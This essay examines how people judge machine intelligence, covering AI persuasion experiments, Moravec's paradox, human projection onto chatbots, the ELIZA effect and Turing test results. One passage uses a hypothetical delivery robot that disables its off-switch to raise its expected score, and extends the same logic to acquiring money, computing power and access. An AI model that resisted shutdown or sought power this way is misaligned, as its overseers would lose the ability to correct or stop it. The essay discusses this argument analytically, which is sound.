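A long run of wins is unlikely to be luck, but the winner may still not be intelligent. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people, and nobody thinks it was intelligent. It spread because each infected person passed on many copies of it. If an agent could easily have won without intelligence, its victory is not good evidence of intelligence, however complete.

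Machines can have similar advantages. A program that buys concert tickets may beat every human fan by sending ten thousand requests in the first second. A computer worm may disable a company's network by copying itself across it, with each copy as simple as the original. A trading program may profit because it receives prices a few milliseconds before its rivals do. These programs win through numbers, copying or earlier access to information, but someone who saw only the result might credit them with cunning.

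Taking away an advantage and rerunning the contest can show what a victory depended on. If the ticket program could send only one request, it would do no better than an ordinary fan. People can disagree, though, about what counts as an outside advantage and what is part of the ability itself, as they did over the enormous number of positions that Deep Blue examined in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. Even so, the method replaces a vague question about how impressive a win was with one that people can answer by experiment.

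### A contest with debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a contest of this kind. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, and they could win up to £1,000.

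The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in their first two studies, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the average for AI, so luck is not a plausible explanation. In a further study, an AI system raised nearly 15 pence more of each participant's £1 bonus for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

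But the AI systems wrote 294 words per message on average and began replying in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the contest with 43 of the debaters, after two practice sessions against the AI, where they saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still won by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

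The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a larger number may be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data do not show which of these explanations is correct.

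If people do treat quantity as a sign of strength, the AI had an advantage similar to the outspoken students'. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had made things up. They also rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker. However, the AI did not win by using more forceful language, because it used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, as well as fewer hedges.

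The contest therefore shows that these systems could change strangers' stated opinions in a short text chat more reliably than expert debaters could. It does not show that they reasoned better about policy. Their lead depended on volume, speed or both, but the researchers limited the two together, so their effects can't be separated. Unlike the ticket program, whose only advantage is speed, the AI was still a very able persuader when restricted to the pace of coached champions, and it tied with them. The tie is only a rough sign of equal skill, though, because the restricted AI's conversations also ran longer, at 6.4 exchanges against 4.7 for the coached debaters.

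Participants rated their partners' arguments, not their partners' intelligence. Someone who reads that AI has beaten debating champions may well conclude that it is more intelligent than they are, but the experiment did not measure that reaction.

### Does an intelligent machine want to dominate?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which doesn't supply the goal itself. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance. A machine that wins every contest can therefore seem to want to win, and some people imagine that it would also want to rule.

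Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to gain social dominance and so to reproduce. Natural selection also gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems never went through it and so had no need to develop them. They also cite female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Steven Pinker similarly argues in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

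The elephants show that intelligence can exist without a constant struggle for rank, but we can't infer from them what a machine would do, since machines differ from elephants at least as much as they differ from people. A drive for power may also have sources other than natural selection. A system that learns by imitating human writing might pick up the behaviour of ambitious people.

### Intelligence as a claim to rule

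The association between intelligence and dominance also has a political history. Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify dominance hierarchies, and he examines its role in patriarchy, colonialism and scientific racism. The reasoning was that superior intelligence gave people a right to rule. Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate for themselves, and European colonisers claimed that the peoples they governed could not govern themselves.

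Such arguments become circular when rulers offer their own power as proof of their intelligence. A coloniser might say that his country conquered another because his people were more intelligent, and that their intelligence entitled them to stay. But conquest, like any other victory, can have causes other than the winner's intelligence. Smallpox, for instance, helped Spain conquer Mexico by killing a large part of the population.

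The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) at Cambridge reports a talk in which Cave applied this history to AI. He argued that fears of machines that outstrip humanity come partly from how people have understood intelligence, because people who have learned that the more intelligent are entitled to rule will see a more intelligent machine as a future ruler. This is a plausible account of where the fear comes from, but as a historical argument it does not measure how many people reason this way today. It also does not show that the fear is mistaken, since people can hold a correct belief for a bad reason.

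### Power as a means to other goals

Critics of Zador and LeCun mostly accept that intelligence doesn't supply goals, but reply that a capable system could have a reason to seek power whatever its goal is, because power helps with most goals. Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 if it delivers a parcel and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that always chooses the higher score would disable the switch, even without a survival instinct or love of power. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and access to other systems.

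The example assumes that the robot chooses by expected score, knows about the switch, can disable it and loses nothing by doing so. If its designers subtract 0.2 for tampering, disabling the switch yields only 0.8, and the robot does better to leave it alone. Zador and LeCun are confident that designers can set suitable goals. They write that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and they cite Isaac Asimov's fictional law that forbids robots to harm humans. Their critics doubt that designers can foresee every way a capable system might gain from taking control. The two sides therefore disagree more about how well people can specify what a machine should do than about what intelligence is.

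The critics' argument also doesn't support the idea that a machine must be intelligent because it has overpowered someone. *Warning intelligence not included* (2017), a Cambridge University Press blog post, argues that the real danger lies in autonomous systems with too little intelligence, since a system needs intelligence to learn other people's values, notice when someone is manipulating it and cope with the unexpected. A delivery robot that pushes a pedestrian aside may be pursuing its goal ruthlessly, or it may not have recognised that a person was in the way.

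## What happens when people assume that machines find hard what humans find hard?

Human projection is the assumption that what is hard, easy or similar for humans is also hard, easy or similar for a machine. It can make people expect too much or too little of a machine. For example, most spectators can't judge how hard chess is for a computer, but they know that people need years to play it well. A program's win therefore impresses them, and they may credit the program with the other abilities of a person who plays at that level.

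### Why human difficulty is a good guide to humans

A maths teacher who sees a new pupil solve a quadratic equation can be fairly sure that the pupil can also add fractions, because hardly anyone learns quadratic equations without learning fractions first. This inference works because pupils mostly find the same problems hard, and those who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Designers of standardised tests make similar assumptions when they place all pupils on one scale of ability and all problems on one scale of difficulty.

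Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that employers compare candidates on specialist skills because they can assume that nearly every adult perceives, reasons and communicates well enough for ordinary work. That assumption isn't safe for AI systems, which don't share our evolutionary history, development or way of thinking. A language model may store far more facts than any person and still be unreliable at perceiving and acting in a visually complex setting.

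### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. For example, it is easier to make a chess-playing robot choose a good move than pick up the piece. This pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they draw on perhaps a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning isn't especially difficult in itself and only seems so because we haven't yet mastered it.

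Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims more cautiously that a task's difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but they did not match people at picking out objects in images until the 2010s.

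The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss the ones that interest them. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. Anyone who leaves out both groups will find that machines are good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning about everyday situations takes common sense, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without it. The paradox also didn't help anyone foresee that computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem for machines, would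 improve dramatically around 2012.

If Narayanan is right, how hard a task is for humans might be a fairly useful guide to how hard it is for machines across all conceivable tasks. But the guide can still fail on the few tasks that matter to someone deciding whether to let a chatbot check her accounts. Judging machines by human difficulty can therefore mislead people when it poorly predicts the machine's errors on the tasks in question, even if machines do not reverse the human order.

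### A model of human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical model with two parts. In the first, which they call the ability model, an observer assumes that any person or machine attempting a set of tasks has a single level of ability. The chance of success on every task rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

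The other part is the projection itself, in which human difficulty colours the observer's view of how hard a task is for the machine:

perceived difficulty for the machine = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the machine

λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the observer correctly judges how hard tasks are for the machine, and at 1 she assumes they are as hard for it as for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by supposing that she starts with human difficulty as her best guess and corrects it using what she knows about the machine. The less reliable her knowledge, the closer λ is to 1.

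An example with invented numbers shows how this affects her judgement. Suppose the maths teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to have high or low ability. High-ability pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while low-ability pupils solve 70% and 10%. She then sees his attempt at one problem.

| What she sees | Chance if ability is high | Chance if ability is low | Probability that ability is high |
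|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy problem | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Passes a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |

She began with even odds, so the last column is the chance for high ability divided by the sum of the two chances. For a failed easy problem, that is 2 ÷ (2 + 30), or about 6%. Failing an easy problem therefore counts much more against the pupil than failing a hard one.

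Now suppose she tests a machine that solves 82% of problems if its ability is high and 50% if it is low, whether people find the problems easy or hard. Its chance of failing any problem is therefore 18% if its ability is high and 50% if it is low. If she starts out thinking high and low ability are equally likely, one failure lowers the probability of high ability to 18 ÷ 68, or about 26%, and one success raises it to about 62%. A mistake on a problem people find easy tells her no more about this machine's ability than a mistake on one they find hard.

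If the teacher applies her figures for pupils to the machine, she will expect it to solve about 13% of hard problems after seeing it fail an easy one, when the correct figure is 58%. She will also expect it to solve 94% of easy problems after seeing it solve a hard one, when the correct figure is 70%.

### Predicting ChatGPT's maths

To find out whether people reason like this teacher, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for pupils from fourth grade to high school. They had adults attempt the problems online and measured how hard each one was for humans by the share who got it wrong. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so its success was uncorrelated with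 how hard people found them.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Each participant attempted ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They overrated it on the easy problems and underrated it on the hard ones. Estimates for a human fell much further, from about 85% to 30%.

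Estimates for ChatGPT may have fallen less steeply with difficulty than estimates for humans because people project only part of human difficulty onto it, or because they think it is better at maths than most people. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants most optimistic about humans. Their estimates for humans fell almost exactly as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. This suggests that a high opinion of ChatGPT's ability accounts for at least part of the difference.

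In the last step, participants learned whether the solver (ChatGPT or the human) had succeeded on one other problem, and revised an earlier estimate. As the model predicts, they raised their estimates more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. For ChatGPT, the problem's difficulty mattered about half as much after a failure as after a success. So, at least in maths, the evidence that impressive successes sway people is stronger than the evidence that silly mistakes put them off.

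### Morgan and the black box

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people may keep a mistaken assumption about a machine even after seeing many of its results. Suppose an observer fully projects human difficulty onto an AI. If she sees it beat people at one of two kinds of task, she concludes that it has more ability than people and so must be better at the other kind too. If it does worse than people, she concludes that it is worse at both. She therefore ends up using it for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to divide the work between the AI and people.

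The researchers tested this with two sets of maths problems, on which people and the AI had these success rates:

| | Problems people find easy | Problems people find hard |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

Participants assigned 60 problems to a human or to the AI and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI could be expected to produce 14.4 successes out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

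One group saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as though someone were typing them. The other group saw it described neutrally as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave all the work to the AI, compared with 15% in the black box group. The share who divided the work in the best way was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. Presenting an AI as human-like seems to encourage people to expect it to succeed and fail at the same things as humans.

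These groups, from the second sample, had only 59 and 58 members. In the first sample, where the groups had 150 and 159 members, the black box also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the share who chose the best division. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems people find hard, so Dreyfuss and Raux told the second sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level.

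The black box also lowered people's initial opinion of the AI, but this explains only part of the result, because the difference remained when the researchers controlled for those opinions. People who saw Morgan tended to expect similar results on easy and hard problems, whereas the black-box group's expectations for the two kinds were uncorrelated by the end. This pattern fits projection better than a general increase in trust, which could have arisen if participants credited Morgan with understanding it lacked, as in the ELIZA effect.

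### Understandable and strange mistakes

People can project their sense of similarity onto machines, as well as their sense of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to one of a set of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a sound answer to a different question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

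Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or prospective parents five real conversations with Dewey, a parenting chatbot. Everyone saw the same three helpful answers, followed by two useless ones that were understandable mistakes for one group and strange mistakes for the other. Other parents had rated both kinds of mistake as equally useless. The strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of participants who saw the understandable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

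In the following three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) asked Dewey something. Because these numbers are so small, the choice of link is much firmer evidence.

The researchers think participants read too much into the strange mistakes, because users find the large majority of Dewey's answers very useful. That is a good reason not to give up on Dewey after two odd replies. But strange mistakes could still be informative, since a chatbot that is accurate overall could do worse on the topics where its mistakes are strangest.

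### Generalizing from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied similar inferences across many more subjects. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 sets on topics including law, literature, mathematics and logic.

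For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, and they were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise. According to its predictions, a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affects what people expect on a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer often does. This resembles the teacher's reaction to an easy mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that their model also explains why people often don't generalize. People may carry conclusions over from maths to physics but not to literature, because they see ability in maths as more closely related to ability in physics.

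When people assume that machines find hard what humans find hard, a better model can be less useful to them than a worse one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic gives it only arithmetic problems and gets no wrong answers. If she then concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

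The researchers tested whether this happens with real models by comparing the answers of eight language models with BERT's predictions, which stood in for users' beliefs. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 came last. But the scores in that case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no users chose which questions to ask. The result is therefore stronger evidence that greater ability did not help cautious users than that it harmed them.

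### How uneven are current systems?

ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and Dreyfuss and Raux say that their maths results do not describe the best systems. Projection remains a problem only if newer systems still have different strengths and weaknesses from people.

Prunty and colleagues examined six AI systems on 18 basic abilities, covering memory, the control of goal-directed behaviour, the understanding of objects and space, and communication. They rated each test question from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability it demands, and estimated the level at which each system begins to fail. The results varied more between abilities than between model families, so unevenness seems to be common to current systems rather than specific to one company's products. The method still relies partly on human difficulty, because the researchers set the levels by roughly how many people could meet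 each demand. But they set them separately for each ability, so they did not have to assume that a system strong in one would be strong in the rest.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) give a starker contrast in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. In 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit for human contestants, while robots, according to a 2026 survey they cite, succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This looks like Moravec's paradox, but because it compares different machines, it is much better evidence of which problems engineers have solved than of whether a given chatbot has uneven abilities. Margondai and colleagues add that the human lead has been shrinking on one test after another, so any list of weaknesses soon goes out of date.

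*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how even slight changes in phrasing, formatting or text length can turn a system's success into failure. A change of format rarely makes a question much harder for a person, so users who judge difficulty by human standards have no reason to expect these failures. The same paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that appeared similar.

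Machines may also differ from people in what they do after making a mistake. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill and gets £4,000 will usually notice the error. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI models are weak in metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own work, and that such gaps underlie their uneven performance. The paper assumes this link without proving it, and acknowledges that new releases may fix particular failures. If the argument is right, a user who trusts a chatbot to catch its own mistakes is projecting a human ability onto it.

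### How one habit leads to over-use and under-use

People who assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for machines rely on a machine too much for easy tasks and too little for hard ones. If the participants who predicted how well ChatGPT would do at maths had acted on their estimates, they would have let it do simple sums unchecked and might not have asked it the hardest problems, although it was about equally likely to get either kind right.

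The first results a user happens to see can then push her towards using AI for everything or for nothing. If a chatbot first solves a problem she couldn't, she may hand over her routine work as well. If it first misspells a common word, she may stop using it, and then she sees no further results that could change her mind. This is why refusing to use AI at all can last indefinitely in Dreyfuss and Raux's model. Someone who uses AI for everything does see it fail at easy tasks, but she judges it by a single level of ability, so she keeps using it for those tasks as long as its overall record seems better than a person's.

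Dreyfuss and Raux's model implies that a firm that assumes AI struggles with the same tasks as humans can first under-use AI and then over-use it as the technology improves. The firm adopts AI later than it should, because failures on easy tasks make it doubt successes on hard ones. Once the AI's combined record is good enough, the firm hands over all the work, including tasks that people still do better. In the experiment with Morgan, giving everything to humans produced 4.3 fewer expected successes out of 20 than the best division of tasks, and giving everything to the AI produced 1.2 fewer. But over-use could easily be the worse mistake with other success rates, or in work where some failures are dangerous.

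Prunty and colleagues think organisations should care more about whether they can predict a system's failures than about its average score. By analogy, they say it is more useful to know that a high jumper clears any bar up to two metres and none above it than to know that she has cleared 85% of her attempts at unknown heights. If a firm could predict which tasks a system would fail, it could keep the system away from them and would not have to check all its work.

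Most users have no such profile to consult, and Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error or a bias. For someone who knows little about how an AI works, human performance is a natural and perhaps rational place to start. She could instead judge the AI separately on each task, which would avoid the false inferences but take many more trials. Which approach works better depends on how closely a task's difficulty for the AI matches its difficulty for humans, and that can change with the next version.

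## How does resemblance to humans affect judgements of intelligence, trust and moral standing?

Human-like behaviour can affect how much people think a machine understands, how far they trust it and whether they think it can be wronged. The best-known example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that did little more than turn people's remarks into questions. In one study, participants were also more likely to delegate all the work to an AI when it was called Morgan and appeared to type its answers.

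### What ELIZA's users credited it with

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations in English. Its most famous version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each remark for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a ready-made phrase. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here". It had no information beyond its list of rules.

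Weizenbaum reported that users credited his program ELIZA with understanding and motives after very short conversations. He thought they unconsciously took its questions as a sign of interest in them, even when they knew it had none. The tendency to credit a simple conversational program with understanding it lacks is now called the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, gave the example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, although it is only displaying a stored message.

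The role of therapist suited ELIZA because a therapist may have good reasons to answer a remark with a question, so patients don't take the question as a sign of ignorance. ELIZA asked questions because it could not give an informed answer, but its users could not easily tell the difference. If it had played a travel agent, its limits would have been obvious as soon as a user asked for a train time.

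Weizenbaum's evidence was anecdotal, and later writers have questioned how far users were really deceived. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that some people tried to expose ELIZA's limits, but many more avoided questions it couldn't handle. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, argues that longer conversations usually turned into play, in which users either provoked ridiculous answers or helped the program stay coherent. Users who helped it presumably knew that it couldn't stay coherent on its own. Weizenbaum said that his secretary had been taken in, but his daughter Miriam objected that he saw only foolishness where someone needed an outlet for her feelings.

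People also describe machines in mental terms without meaning them literally. Charles Babbage did this in the nineteenth century when he described part of a calculating machine, because he found the terms convenient. So what people say to or about a program is weak evidence of what they believe about it. Ratings and forced choices are better evidence, though people can answer those half-seriously too.

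### From fluent language to thought

ELIZA borrowed most of its sentences from its users, whereas a modern language model composes its own and can write fluently on almost any subject. Fluency is a fairly good sign of knowledge in people, because few people who know nothing about tax law could talk about it smoothly for ten minutes.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, warn against assuming that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, or that one that is bad at thinking must be bad at language. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Functional competence depends on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as reasoning,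 knowing facts and working out what other people have in mind. For example, "The box cost more than the trophy, so the trophy was more expensive" is grammatical, but its reasoning is wrong.

Their distinction draws on research into the human brain. The regions that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems, and some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do sums or play chess. Language and thought can therefore be separate in humans, but how separate they are in a particular model has to be tested. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their time to be much stronger in formal than in functional competence, and models have since become much better at reasoning.

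*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether readers notice when smooth prose has lost part of its content. The researchers showed 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, original texts beside the results of a program called TransLingo, which had supposedly translated them into Chinese and back into English. The researchers had prepared all the results beforehand. Some participants read simple stories, and others read passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Each result came in two versions, one easier to read and one that a researcher had revised to restore missing content.

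| Original text and version | Overlap in content words | Quality (1 to 7) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story, easier to read | 38% | 5.27 | 5.81 |
| Simple story, more faithful | 71% | 5.85 | 6.21 |
| *Meditations*, easier to read | 14% | 5.21 | 5.64 |
| *Meditations*, more faithful | 45% | 5.23 | 5.54 |

The overlap is the share of content words in either the original or the result that appear in both. For the simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher in quality and the program as more intelligent. For the *Meditations*, their ratings did not reliably differ between the versions, although the easier one had lost far more of the original.

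Participants may have found the difficult passages too hard to compare, or they may have been grateful for a version they could follow, and the study can't separate these explanations. The researchers didn't assign the versions at random. They tested them in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people were getting used to chatbots. The study used only two texts of each kind, so the result may not hold for others. But it suggests that fluency misleads people most when they can't easily check the content, since the same kind of reader noticed the losses in a simple story.

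### Passing for a human

Turing's test relies entirely on resemblance in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the human. The judges were students at a Californian university and people recruited online. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the program as the human about half the time.

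| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human over the real person nearly three times out of four. Without the part, the same model was picked about half as often. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how it presented itself. ELIZA, which could only rearrange sentences, did about as well as GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs.

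Judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences. They explained their decisions more often by the style of the writing, the flow of the conversation and the partner's personality than by knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen had asked them to identify the human, so they didn't need to decide which partner was more intelligent. A partner that multiplied two ten-digit numbers in a second would have shown more ability than most people have, but judges would have identified it as a machine.

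The results therefore show that two of these systems could pass for a person in five minutes of casual conversation. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems are intelligent, or even whether the judges thought they were. A judge who set a hard problem and asked follow-up questions for an hour would learn more about a program's abilities, and might also find it easier to tell that it was a program.

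### What people consider out of a machine's reach

McCoy and Ullman, in *A Minimal Turing Test* (2018), reduced the Turing test's conversation to a single word. They asked people to imagine standing with a smart robot before a judge who could not see either of them. Each would give one word, and whichever the judge took for the robot would die. After exclusions, 936 people gave 428 different words. The most common was "love", from 134 people, followed by "compassion", "human" and "please". Other answers included "banana", "God" and "poop".

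Three people then sorted the words by two kinds of mental ability that psychologists often distinguish. Agency covers thinking, planning, memory and self-control, and experience covers feelings such as pain, hunger and joy. About 40% of participants had given a word that most of the sorters linked to experience, while only 7% had given one linked to agency. This agrees with earlier research in which people rated robots fairly high on agency but low on experience.

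The answers show which differences between humans and machines people thought of when they needed one that would persuade somebody else. They are weaker evidence that people think machines can reason but not feel. The story described the robot as smart, so participants would have gained little by mentioning thought, and the threat of death probably prompted words such as "please" and "mercy". The people who sorted the words also agreed only moderately with one another, and most of the distinct words fitted neither category.

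Another 2,084 people acted as judges, each deciding which of two words came from a human. On average, 70% of judges agreed on the answer. For example, 71% chose "mercy" over "banana". But apart from "love", a word's popularity among contestants hardly predicted how well it persuaded judges. Contestants shared a rough idea of what separates people from machines, but they were not good at guessing which word would persuade. Even "love" may not be strong evidence of a human, because a program can print it as easily as "banana", and one that has learned from human writing could well choose it.

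People can also treat a machine as capable of thought without expecting it to think about goals as a person does. In *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, Levin, Saylor and colleagues told 23 students about invented features of a man's mind and asked whether a computer would share them. Students said it would share 64% of the features that involved basic processing, such as the way memory groups events by time, but only 39% of those that involved understanding people's goals and beliefs, such as a rule for predicting what somebody will do next.

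In a further experiment, 33 people predicted the behaviour of a man, a robot or a computer with a camera. In one scenario, the agent had reached for one of two objects. The objects then swapped places, and participants predicted whether the agent would next reach for the same object or the same place. The same object was the goal-directed answer, because reaching for it suggests that the agent wanted that object rather than that it was repeating a fixed movement. Across six scenarios of this kind, participants gave the goal-directed answer 59% of the time for the man, 45% for the robot and 38% for the computer.

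The robot had a head, arms and legs, but its human shape had no consistent effect. In some scenarios people expected it to be more goal-directed than the man, and in others about as mechanical as the computer, or more so. Levin and colleagues suggest that participants had no settled idea of robots and formed a new judgement each time. Among the students, giving the robot a more human name and description also changed little.

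These findings are fragile. Only 10 to 12 participants answered questions about each entity, and the scenarios described the man and the robot in the language of intentions but the computer in more mechanical terms, which could explain some of the difference. Even for the man, the goal-directed answer was not much more common than the mechanical one. The study also predates everyday use of chatbots, and people who now talk to them daily may have different expectations.

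### Perceived intelligence, human likeness and trust

Two studies from August and September 2026 examined how judgements of intelligence relate to anthropomorphism and trust. One is the translation study by Mao and colleagues. In the other, *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, largely the same team showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check, and each version came with or without a short explanation of the output.

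The table gives the strength of each link as a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.65 means that people who rated the first quality one standard deviation higher tended to rate the second 0.65 standard deviations higher, with the model's other predictors held constant.

| Link | Translation program | Reddit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence and anthropomorphism | 0.65 | 0.39 |
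| Perceived intelligence and trust | 0.29 | 0.65 for ability, 0.49 for integrity, 0.36 for benevolence |
| Anthropomorphism and trust | 0.67 | 0.02 for ability, 0.07 for integrity, 0.34 for benevolence |

The Reddit study distinguished between trust in the assistant's ability (that it was competent), integrity (that it was honest) and benevolence (that it had the user's interests in mind). People who found the assistant more human-like thought it more benevolent, but they did not think it more competent and did not reliably think it more honest. The translation study's result seems to differ, since human likeness was closely associated with trust in the program's accuracy.

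The questionnaires probably explain much of this difference. Reddit users said whether the assistant felt like a person and had a personality of its own. The people who judged TransLingo rated how well it could understand, anticipate and plan, and one of the four questions about its human likeness asked how smart it seemed. Someone who thinks a translation program is smart and understands the text will naturally expect accurate translations. The links in that study may therefore be strong partly because the researchers asked for nearly the same opinion several times.

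In the Reddit study, participants gave the assistant an average of 3.84 out of 5 for intelligence, but only 2.61 out of 7 for human likeness. These averages suggest that people can consider an assistant intelligent without finding it humanlike.

The coefficients in the table do not show that one judgement caused another, because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting and someone who likes AI may have rated everything higher. The Reddit experiment assigned the assistant's features at random, so it could show what those features caused. Displaying three functions made the assistant seem to have more functions, but it raised perceived intelligence only slightly, and that rise was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Adding an explanation had no effect on perceived intelligence. The experiment therefore did not change perceived intelligence clearly enough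 to show what such a change would cause.

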